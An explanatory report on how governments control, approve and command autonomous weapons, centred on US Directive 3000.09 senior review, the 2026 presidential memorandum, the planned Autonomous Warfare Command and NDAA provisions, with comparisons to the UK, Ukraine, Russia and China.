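# Control, ownership and expendability of autonomous military systems at the strategic level

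## What does governing autonomous weapons at the strategic level mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Simple precursors date from the Second World War, when Germany and the United States both used torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a vessel. Governing autonomous weapons at the strategic level means making the decisions about them that fall to heads of state, ministers, legislatures and top commanders: whether to buy them at all, who may send them into a conflict or call them off, what rights the manufacturer keeps, and how many machines the country is willing to lose. Most public argument about these weapons concerns a later and narrower decision, whether a person should have to approve a strike in the seconds before it happens.

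### Weapons, remote-controlled craft and software

The definition above comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 text, quoted in Heller (2023), is broad enough to include systems that a human operator supervises and can override.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, which Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, defines as a weapon that stays over an area for a long time waiting for targets to appear. The people who launch a Harpy know what kind of radar it will look for, where and for how long, but not which radar it will hit, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Dutch government's advisers on international law (CAVV).

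In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target and when. A person chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a GPS-guided bomb, before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

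A remotely piloted drone, like an autonomous one, has nobody on board, but a person elsewhere steers it and decides when to fire. The Protector, an armed, uncrewed Israeli patrol boat, works this way. People call both kinds of machine drones, and the confusion has spread to diplomacy. Heather Roff helped develop the idea of "meaningful human control" used in treaty talks. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she complains that criticism of "drone warfare" filled many of the early years of the debate on autonomous weapons, although humans piloted those drones.

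AI decision-support software sorts intelligence, suggests targets or estimates the effects of an attack, but it does not fire weapons, and a person acts on its output. According to Responsible Statecraft, a UN Panel of Experts concluded that forces fighting in Sudan had used AI to help select targets, and that this had at times contributed to attacks on civilians. Older programs do similar work. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) mentions DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage for military planners and may be too simple to count as AI.

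Unlike the Pentagon, the Dutch councils count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The Patriot air-defence system can select and shoot down missiles by itself while its crew watches, so it is autonomous under the American definition but not the Dutch one. A minister's promise to give up autonomous weapons would therefore mean very different things depending on which definition applied.

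### From the budget vote to the strike

Armies divide war into three levels. According to *Levels of War*, a US Army training text, the strategic level concerns national security and the use of forces to reach national objectives, the operational level concerns campaigns, and the tactical level concerns battles and engagements. The boundaries are blurry, and American doctrine also has a "theater-strategic" level that overlaps with the others (National Defense University Press, 2016).

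To illustrate the levels, suppose a small NATO member buys 400 loitering drones to attack air-defence radars. Each can search an area on its own and crash into a radar that fits its instructions. Some years later the alliance goes to war and uses them. The wartime steps below follow the NATO targeting procedure that Ekelhof reconstructed from doctrine, training courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

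| Step | Level | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Strategic | Defence minister and parliament | Whether to buy the drones, at what price, with what rights to the software, and whether they need to come back |
| Entry into service | Strategic | Minister, on advice from testers and military lawyers | Whether the armed forces may use the drone, and for what |
| Going to war | Strategic | North Atlantic Council, where the member states' representatives sit | Whether to intervene, what the end state should be, which broad sets of targets are open to attack |
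| Campaign tasks | Operational | Joint force commander | That breaking the enemy's air defences comes first |
| Target list | Operational | Joint force commander, with a board of legal, political and military advisers | Which radar sites to attack, and in what order |
| Choice of means | Operational | Joint force commander and planning staff | Drones instead of crewed aircraft, and which part of the force sends them |
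| Mission plan | Tactical | Air component commander and the launching unit | The hour, the search area and the length of the search |
| Engagement | Tactical | Nobody; the software matches a signal | Which radar the drone hits |

Most decisions about targets are made before anyone launches a drone. Ekelhof stresses that target selection runs from the top down and starts with political guidance, before the formal procedure begins. Staff then study the enemy's air defences as a connected system, check the intelligence on each site, and assess whether hitting it would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. This work can take many months and ideally starts in peacetime, which is politically awkward because it means planning strikes on a country one is not fighting.

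When something goes wrong, though, attention goes to the operator, at the bottom of the table. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, from the US military academy's Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks only whether the operator was in control. The paper presents this as the wrong question because it leaves out the people who designed the weapon and the campaign planner who allowed it into that environment.

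### Control, ownership and expendability

Arguments about a fleet like this one tend to run together three questions with separate answers.

Control is about who may order the system into action, limit what it does or stop it. Roff's essay borrows a distinction from US military doctrine between positive control, the assurance that forces will carry out authorised orders, and negative control, the prevention of unauthorised use. A drone that always launches on command, but that a thief could also launch, is under positive control only. Whether anyone can stop a weapon in flight is a separate matter that can be decided during procurement, as it was with LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers in a search area of 62 square miles. It tested well, but according to Work, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they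 judged the risk of unintended attacks too high. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would also have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

Ownership covers who holds title to the hardware and software and who has the right to change them. The hypothetical country might own all 400 airframes but only license the software. Weapons of this type carry a library of approved targets and attack only what is in it. If the contract allows only the manufacturer to make changes, a commander who wants to remove one radar type from the library has to ask the company to do it.

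A machine is expendable if its owner accepts its loss in advance. Work notes that munitions are generally single-use while weapon systems are generally built to last, and a loitering drone does not fit neatly into either category. A middle class of "attritable" craft is reusable but cheap enough to lose.

Control, ownership and expendability do not determine one another. The Harpy's owner expects to lose it and cannot recall it, while the Protector's owner wants the boat back and steers it throughout. But a state could also buy a one-way drone with a recall link, or an expensive reusable one whose software only the manufacturer may modify. A government willing to lose a drone may still care a great deal about what it hits.

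### The machine that draws up the target list

One reason to govern autonomous weapons above the level of the single strike is that the most important task a machine could take over is deciding what to attack. In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, Roff (2014) complains that the debate at the time mostly concerned whether a robot could spare noncombatants. Militaries set objectives, work out from them what to attack, and put the results on a list, rather than sending weapons out to look for enemies in general. Roff calls making that list "inherently strategic". A machine that could do it would undermine the existing command structure and, Roff concludes, leave humans with no real use.

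The machine has moved up from the last row of the table to the fifth. The commander can still refuse the list, but the judgement about what would help win the war came from the machine.

Ekelhof uses the example of an oil refinery to show how much judgement this takes. Bombing it might start a huge fire, endanger the population and ruin the plant permanently, and whoever wins the war may have to pay for rebuilding it. Disabling it by non-lethal means might be better. The choice depends on what the attacker wants the country to look like afterwards, which no sensor can determine. US Air Force doctrine warns officers against "blind target servicing", in which they work through targets and lose sight of the strategy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly warns that an organisation using data-driven targeting can get very good at producing targets without getting closer to victory.

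Machines can take over targeting work through the staff's software, without any weapon that runs the whole process from setting the objective to choosing the time of attack. In 2015 the Dutch councils thought such a weapon unlikely for decades and doubted that any state would want one, and they may still be right. But intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting by Ekelhof's account, and the new tools arrived there first. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, discuss AI agents in battlefield management systems that set goals and plan actions, and warn that unexpected behaviour there could produce unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving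 up their own role.

This is a milder problem than the one Roff described, since officers still sign the list. How much milder depends on whether they had the ability and time to produce a different list themselves. Ekelhof thinks the tools could also strengthen human control by helping commanders understand the situation better.

Roff later extended the argument to the decision to go to war. *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality* (Roff, 2015) argues that even a clear case of self-defence would not justify a war waged with autonomous weapons, partly because using them would damage the chances of a peaceful settlement. This very strong conclusion rests on a prediction about how enemies react to such weapons, which cannot be checked by philosophy alone.

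### The wider loop

The Dutch councils reach the upper levels through a different argument. They point out that the usual question of whether a human is "in the loop" could refer to either of two loops. The narrow loop covers selecting and engaging a particular target. The wider one is the whole targeting process, including objectives, choice of weapon, planning and estimates of harm to civilians. An autonomous weapon leaves people out of the narrow loop, but they remain decisive in the wider one because they set the type of target, the area and the duration. On this view, the weapon itself decides nothing, because a commander has already made the definitive decision to use force by choosing to deploy it.

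This demands a lot of that commander, who must know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors and whether civilians are nearby. The councils ask for an informed and conscious decision, enough information about the target, weapon and setting to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a realistically tested weapon operated by trained people. They also observe that an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, knowing nothing else, does not exercise meaningful control, so having a human in the narrow loop does not guarantee such control.

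At the strategic level, the councils also worry that autonomous weapons on opposing sides might start a "flash war" before political leaders could react. The weapons might interact as fast as the automated trading involved in the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 10 percent within minutes. The councils therefore want people in the wider loop above all for decisions that could escalate a conflict. However, they add that autonomous missile defences may have a calming effect, because they make a surprise attack less rewarding.

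### Is control in advance too remote?

Critics consider the wider loop far too permissive. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Thomas Nash, then director of the British disarmament group Article 36, told diplomats in Geneva that the law requires commanders to judge each attack individually (Nash, 2014). By that standard, a general who approves a search area in advance has not judged the target a drone later finds there.

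Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, make the objection more precise by arguing that the Dutch approach offers little help with targets of opportunity, which nobody identified at the planning stage, and works worst where civilians are present. They propose five levels of control, from the highest, where a human selects the target and starts the attack, to the lowest, where the weapon does both from goals set at the outset. They think a human should choose each target by default, if necessary from a machine's suggestions. Human approval of the machine's choice could suffice for targets that planners have already mapped, and supervision with a veto could suffice for defending occupied sites or vehicles against incoming missiles. They would rule out the lowest level, which includes the 400 drones.

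Wood (2026) gives the fullest reply in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that setting limits on a weapon beforehand is a way of controlling it, just as someone who sets a thermostat in the morning controls the office temperature all day. If an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, its user can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are asleep. Range, fuel, sensors and a shutdown timer also limit what the weapon can do. Wood adds that armies have long used anti-tank mines and long-range artillery without watching them hit their targets, and that "attack" in international law can mean a larger operation, so a duty to judge each attack does not necessarily require judging each explosion.

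Work makes a practical version of the same point with the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. Work suggests that a ban on such weapons may lead commanders to use unguided ones that kill more bystanders. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), from the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, questions whether even the operator of a crewed weapon has meaningful control.

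The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and their disagreement depends on how much can change between the human decision and the impact. Very little can change for a drone that searches an empty stretch of front for one hour and reacts only to military radar, so Wood's reply seems convincing in that case. Much more can change when a drone roams a city for a day looking for vehicles, and no setting chosen in the morning will deal with a school bus that arrives at noon. The Dutch councils accept that control weakens as the search gets longer, the area wider and the surroundings less predictable, and that it ends if people can no longer foresee how the weapon will behave. Wood likewise assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The objection therefore shows that planning is not always enough, but it does not show that planning fails to count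 as control. In the LOCAAS decision, officials kept a weapon out of service altogether, which is hard to describe as anything but control.

Wood's reply depends on a person setting the limits, which Roff's argument puts in doubt. Wood distinguishes machines that extend a user's will from machines to which the user offloads it. If software proposes the targets, the search area and the weapon, and a tired commander approves them, the drone still follows its instructions faithfully, but it is much less clear that those instructions express the commander's will.

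## Who in the United States approves and commands autonomous weapons?

Current Pentagon policy requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, to approve a new autonomous weapon before full development starts, unless it is exempt. The vice chairman and a slightly different pair of under secretaries must approve it again before troops use it in operations. After that, the decision to use it usually belongs to a combatant commander, such as the four-star officer who directs American forces in Europe or the Pacific.

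In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise this policy, and five days later a Senate committee finished a bill that would write much of the existing version into law. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

### Which weapons need senior review

The US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons from design to use, but excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed craft and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters for the problem Roff raised about machines that draw up target lists. A program that recommends radar sites to a general as targets does not fire anything, so it can enter service without any of the approvals that a weapon needs.

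Designers must make every weapon covered by the directive allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander could meet the requirement by setting the target type and search area in advance, so American policy is close to Wood's view of control.

Only autonomous weapons need senior review, which is high-level approval before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Because classification depends on intended use, a homing missile fired at one formation is semi-autonomous, even if it chooses which tank to hit after launch. The same missile would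 be autonomous if the operator sent it to look for any tank of that model.

Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base or crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the systems fire only at objects such as missiles and drones. The same goes for supervised systems that guard uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too, but no exemption covers a weapon that selects people as targets on its own.

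### What the officials check

Officials examine much the same issues in both reviews. They judge a design and plans in the first, and a finished weapon with its crew and test results in the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
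| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that controls, training and doctrine make it possible |
| Failure and tampering | The design keeps the risk low | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
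| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

At the first review, the officials must also verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will end the engagement or get input from an operator if it cannot. They must check that its targeting logic and planned use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. For a weapon that contains AI, they apply the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

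The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly rules out minimising failure by never firing. This is reasonable for a military, but it leaves the officials to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### One drone's route through the review

Suppose the US Army wants the radar-hunting drone from the earlier example. The drone is autonomous because its crew chooses a type of radar, not a particular one. It needs senior review because it attacks rather than defends. If the Army is unsure, it can consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes officials from the policy, buying, research, legal and testing offices and from the Joint Staff.

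The Army can do research and build early prototypes without the three signatures. Formal development starts later, at a fixed milestone for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. At that point the Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy. The reviewers would want to know what the drone does if it finds nothing within its hour, and whether it can tell an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport.

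If they approve, the Army develops and tests the drone, then applies again before fielding it. Drones the Army calls prototypes also need this second review if they are going into operational use, because the directive counts that as fielding however the Army bought them. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

An approved weapon must go back through both reviews if its target set, algorithm or environment changes "substantially" from what the officials approved. Teaching the drone to recognise missile trucks, for example, could require new reviews. The directive does not define "substantially", but the working group can advise. A combatant commander who receives the drones must use them in line with their approval, and must obtain senior review before converting an exempt weapon to a use that requires it.

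If a war starts while the drone is halfway through testing, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The deputy secretary can grant the waiver alone. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long the waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, and the separate requirements to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it still apply.

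The American rule does not require the president or the defense secretary to sign at any stage. In the imaginary NATO country, a minister approved the drone's entry into service, but the American rule leaves that decision to officials one or two levels lower.

### The order to revise the directive

A president can order the Pentagon to rewrite its directives, as Trump did on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The secretary must also review the directive every year to keep up with AI.

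The memorandum gives few details of the new text. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's AI policy, which includes rapid adoption, the removal of "unnecessary barriers", rigorous testing, and rules on what AI suppliers may do to systems the military depends on. AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition overlaps with human judgment over the use of force, but a person could meet it by correcting a weapon after it makes a mistake. The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", either to keep the phrase or to drop it.

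The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could "herald a major change" in policy on autonomous warfare. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on the same day, 12 June, to warn against a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might respond by closing bases or airspace. An adversary that understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an attack.

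This strategic argument for a technical safeguard is good but limited. The United States fights far from home and needs other governments' permission to do so, and a single drone strike on the wrong village could do it more harm than destroying the target would do good. But Gallego cites no case of this happening, and he asks in the letter whether the Pentagon has assessed the danger at all. The letter also covers AI software that recommends targets, which the directive leaves out.

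The directive's definitions are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them instead of starting again, and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions deserve more attention than they get, because they determine which weapons go to senior review. If a new directive let "specific target group" include every radar of one type in a province, the Army's drone would count as semi-autonomous and would no longer go to the three officials for review, even though their powers would be unchanged.

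News coverage from September to early December 2026 appears to contain no report of a revised directive. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it, and the memorandum called for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Until a revision is published, the 2023 directive is the best guide to the rules.

### Who buys the weapons and who commands them

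Approving a weapon for fielding is separate from ordering its use. The American chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the combatant commanders. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, then hand them to those commanders for operations. Two reorganisations in 2026 affected this division, one in procurement and the other in both procurement and operations.

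The change in buying came first. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that at the start of July Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A portfolio manager oversees a group of purchasing programmes, and this one reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership. The manager acquires drones and defences against them but has no authority to send them into battle, and the 2023 directive does not give the manager a vote in senior review. If the Army's drone came under this manager, the under secretaries and the vice chairman would still have to approve it.

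In June, before Hegseth took up the idea, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that a four-star general would lead it. The command would prepare forces, run joint training, write doctrine, make the services' systems work together and have a part in their operational use.

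Hegseth announced a similar body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up a corresponding component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*) and said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

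That phrase describes a break with the usual division of labour. The main precedent is US Special Operations Command, which fights like a combatant command but also develops and buys some of its own equipment. Directive 3000.09 gives its commander the same duties as the service secretaries when it develops autonomous weapons. If the new command got similar powers, one general could develop a drone, request its approval and take part in directing its use. This might help the command use lessons from the front to improve its drones faster. It would also remove some of the friction between the people who want a weapon and the people who have to answer for building it, leaving senior review as one of the few checks from outside the command.

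The command is still only a plan. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, so Hegseth set up an interim team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The team is to confer with Congress about the new powers by 31 December 2026, the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation.

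The limits of delegation are unclear. A secretary can reassign staff and programmes and delegate powers that the office already holds, but not powers that only Congress can grant. The Pentagon might end up with a headquarters that does much of the planned work without the full legal status of a combatant command. Lawmakers would then have less say over its design than if they had established it by statute.

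Money is another obstacle. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the command's start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, and that the bill's passage was in doubt. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the Senate's defence spending bill, has little enthusiasm for this kind of funding. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drones among the areas that need steady yearly increases and says that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring progress.

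### What the Senate committee wrote in June

The Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, finished on 10 June, also contained rules for the weapons themselves. The fullest account is the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would have required "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's own phrase, and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also gave the phrase some content. Systems would have to:

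- allow human supervision and give the people in charge enough data to monitor them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that permits manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

These rules could cause problems for the Army's drone. The 2023 directive requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the set limits to break off or consult an operator, and a shutdown timer might satisfy that. The AI principle about deactivating a misbehaving system suggests a stronger safeguard but does not specify a method. The Senate's wording comes much closer to requiring a link through which a person can take over. As the LOCAAS case showed, such a link raises the cost of a small munition and gives the enemy something to attack. Record-keeping is also difficult,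 because a drone that destroys itself destroys its records unless it transmits them first. How much the rules would restrict the drone depends on whether the Pentagon could count preset limits as supervision.

The draft would also have written the existing review process into law, along with criteria for testing. A defense secretary would then have needed another act of Congress, rather than just a new directive, to change or abolish senior review. The step was pointed, coming five days after NSPM-11. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year in which Congress and the Pentagon had quarrelled in public. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

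The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

Perhaps the most useful provision would have required the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because the fault can still be fixed before anyone is hurt. If a Navy drone nearly attacked a fishing boat because of a glitch in its image recognition, the officials reviewing an Army drone with the same software ought to hear about it.

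### What survived in the December compromise

The Senate and the House write separate versions of the NDAA and then negotiate a common text. According to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026), the House Armed Services Committee released the compromise on 8 December 2026. It was still a bill on that date and did not have the force of law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) opens with titles on procurement and on research and testing. Several of their sections concern autonomy:

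| Section | Subject, from its heading |
|---|---|
| 113 | Standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones |
| 212 | Deputy directors of operational testing, and access to annual reports |
| 217 | A test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs |
| 218 | An alternative testing pathway for certain programmes |
| 226 | Operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels |
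| 241 | A plan and report on drone-centred reconnaissance units and autonomous capabilities |

None of the headings in these two titles mentions the Senate's rules on human judgment, the incident repository or the robotics command. The repository in section 217 belongs to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, and its heading does not mention accidents or near misses, so there is no basis for treating it as the one the Senate proposed.

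Negotiators may have kept the framework and the command even though neither appears in these titles, because Congress normally places provisions on the Pentagon's organisation in a later title, and rules on AI could also appear further on. As of 9 December 2026, it was therefore unclear whether either had survived. The Project Agincourt memo offers slight evidence that the bill leaves out the powers Hegseth wants. Under the memo, the Pentagon confers with Congress about those powers until the end of December, three weeks after the compromise text came out, and the memo already provides for the possibility that Congress passes no legislation. But negotiators could have included the Senate's own version of the command without waiting for those talks to end.

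The compromise does not seem to solve the command's funding problem either. It meets Trump's main defence request but leaves out a further $350 billion in mandatory spending that the White House wanted (Carter, 2026, *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*).

### Does senior review slow weapons down?

Many people in Washington think the Pentagon takes too long to approve weapons. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that held back AI. The Senate appropriators complain of a "lagging pace" in buying innovative technology. A spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth reissued counter-drone guidance aimed at what Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’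 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, calls "historically lengthy approval processes".

These complaints are about the purchasing system as a whole. Counter-drone weapons are a particularly poor argument against senior review, because most of the likely ones are exempt from it. A supervised gun that shoots down drones over an American base can go into service without the three signatures, so if it takes years to arrive, senior review is not the cause.

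There is also some evidence that senior review was barely happening. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who stated in 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo this review. The review therefore cannot have held up many weapons by then, though it may have discouraged the services from proposing weapons that would need it. Breaking Defense (2023) described the original process as "amorphous", and a programme manager might well prefer a semi-autonomous design to an approval process that nobody had completed. The 2019 statement cannot show how many weapons officials have reviewed since.

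A better argument for speed is that weapons may change more often in the next few years. Senior review suits a weapon that changes every few years, but Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and companies to adapt drones in rapid cycles, a lesson he draws from Ukraine. If an enemy disguises its radars in March and the Army needs new recognition software in April, two rounds of approval from some of the Pentagon's busiest officials could be a serious handicap. The directive reduces this problem by requiring a new review only for substantial changes, and it also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. But someone still has to decide which updates are substantial, and would have to do so every week for a fleet that gets weekly software updates. Clearer thresholds, or advance approval for a defined range of updates, would deal with this without removing the review.

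### Is it too weak?

Critics on the other side think the review stops very little. Human Rights Watch objects above all to the waiver for urgent need, which it counts among the "significant loopholes" that survived from the 2012 version. The worry is understandable, since urgent need is most likely in wartime, when a badly tested weapon can do the most damage. But a country under attack may have good reason to accept a weapon it would reject in peacetime. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and requires no review afterwards. Adding both would meet much of the objection.

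The 2023 revision of the directive may have made autonomous weapons easier to build. The Arms Control Association observed at the time that it showed developers how to get approval, and that the words "provide sufficient confidence" appeared six times in the new text and nowhere in the old one. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense agreed that the revision made a vague process workable without imposing major new limits, and they meant this largely as praise. A clear procedure is compatible with strict standards, and developers who know the questions in advance may design safer weapons, but the directive's length is not evidence of a policy of restraint.

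A further weakness is that everyone who can approve a weapon or waive its review works for the same department. The under secretaries are political appointees and may be reluctant to refuse a weapon that the secretary has publicly promised. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials ever refuse a weapon. A statute would prevent a secretary from abolishing the procedure, but it could not make the officials who run it sceptical.

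Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the officials reviewing it must verify that it has been tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The services do most of this testing for them, while the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In the same summer, the Senate committee proposed to make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

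A cut of this size would weaken senior review more than most changes to the directive's wording would. The same three officials would still sign the approval, but they would depend more heavily on test results from the service that wants the weapon. The cut was a request, and Congress decides the budget. The compromise NDAA has a section on the testing office's deputy directors, but the section's heading does not show how many testers the office would have.

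## How do China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom keep top-level control?

All four governments keep final authority over their armed forces at the top, but only the United Kingdom appears to have published a procedure for deciding who approves a weapon that uses AI. Ukraine and Russia have each created a separate force for uncrewed systems, while China and the United Kingdom spread uncrewed systems across their existing services.

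| | Who approves autonomous weapons | Who commands uncrewed forces | What stated policy asks of people | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A single service, a joint committee or a top official, depending on the risk; ministers by exception | The existing services; no separate branch | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | The rules and a yearly summary, but not individual approvals |
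| Ukraine | The Defence Ministry clears models for supply; no known public procedure for autonomy | Unmanned Systems Forces since 2024, alongside drone crews in ordinary brigades | Little that is specific to autonomy | Strike videos, which seldom show who chose the target |
| Russia | No known public procedure | Unmanned Systems Forces, announced in December 2024, alongside drone crews in other units | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Wreckage and press investigations |
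| China | No known public procedure; the Central Military Commission has the final say | Regional theatre commands; no separate branch as of the 2024 reorganisation | The ability to suspend a weapon at any time | Diplomatic papers, parades and trade shows |

### Britain matches the signature to the risk

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets rules for far more than weapons, including personnel software and tools that suggest courses of action to a commander. A program that recommends radar sites to a general would need approval in Britain, but not under the American directive.

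In the UK Ministry of Defence, each project gets an ethical risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The service or agency running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a ministry-wide committee, such as the one that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. The rules require special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which mostly means weapons, but weapons projects do not automatically go to the second permanent secretary or ministers.

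The rating measures the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming they work as intended. If the British Army wanted the radar-hunting drone from the earlier examples, its engineers might rate the danger of hitting a civilian airport's radar as severe, add a geographic limit that keeps the drone away from airports, and rate the remaining danger as moderate. The Army could then approve the drone itself. This sensibly saves senior people's time if the limit works, but it also means that a team's confidence in its own safeguards affects how senior the reviewer is. Under the American rule, the same drone would need senior review however safe the Army believed it to be.

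JSP 936 does not list forbidden systems. The Ministry of Defence says compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and thinks most concepts can probably be delivered ethically. Engineers must limit a system's behaviour, for instance by area, time or function, which is the kind of advance control that Wood defends. If nobody can explain a particular software decision, the ministry relies on tests of the system's overall performance. Staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

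The rules are less strict than their frequent use of "must" suggests. Teams that cannot comply may "tailor" the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state". The document is also internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

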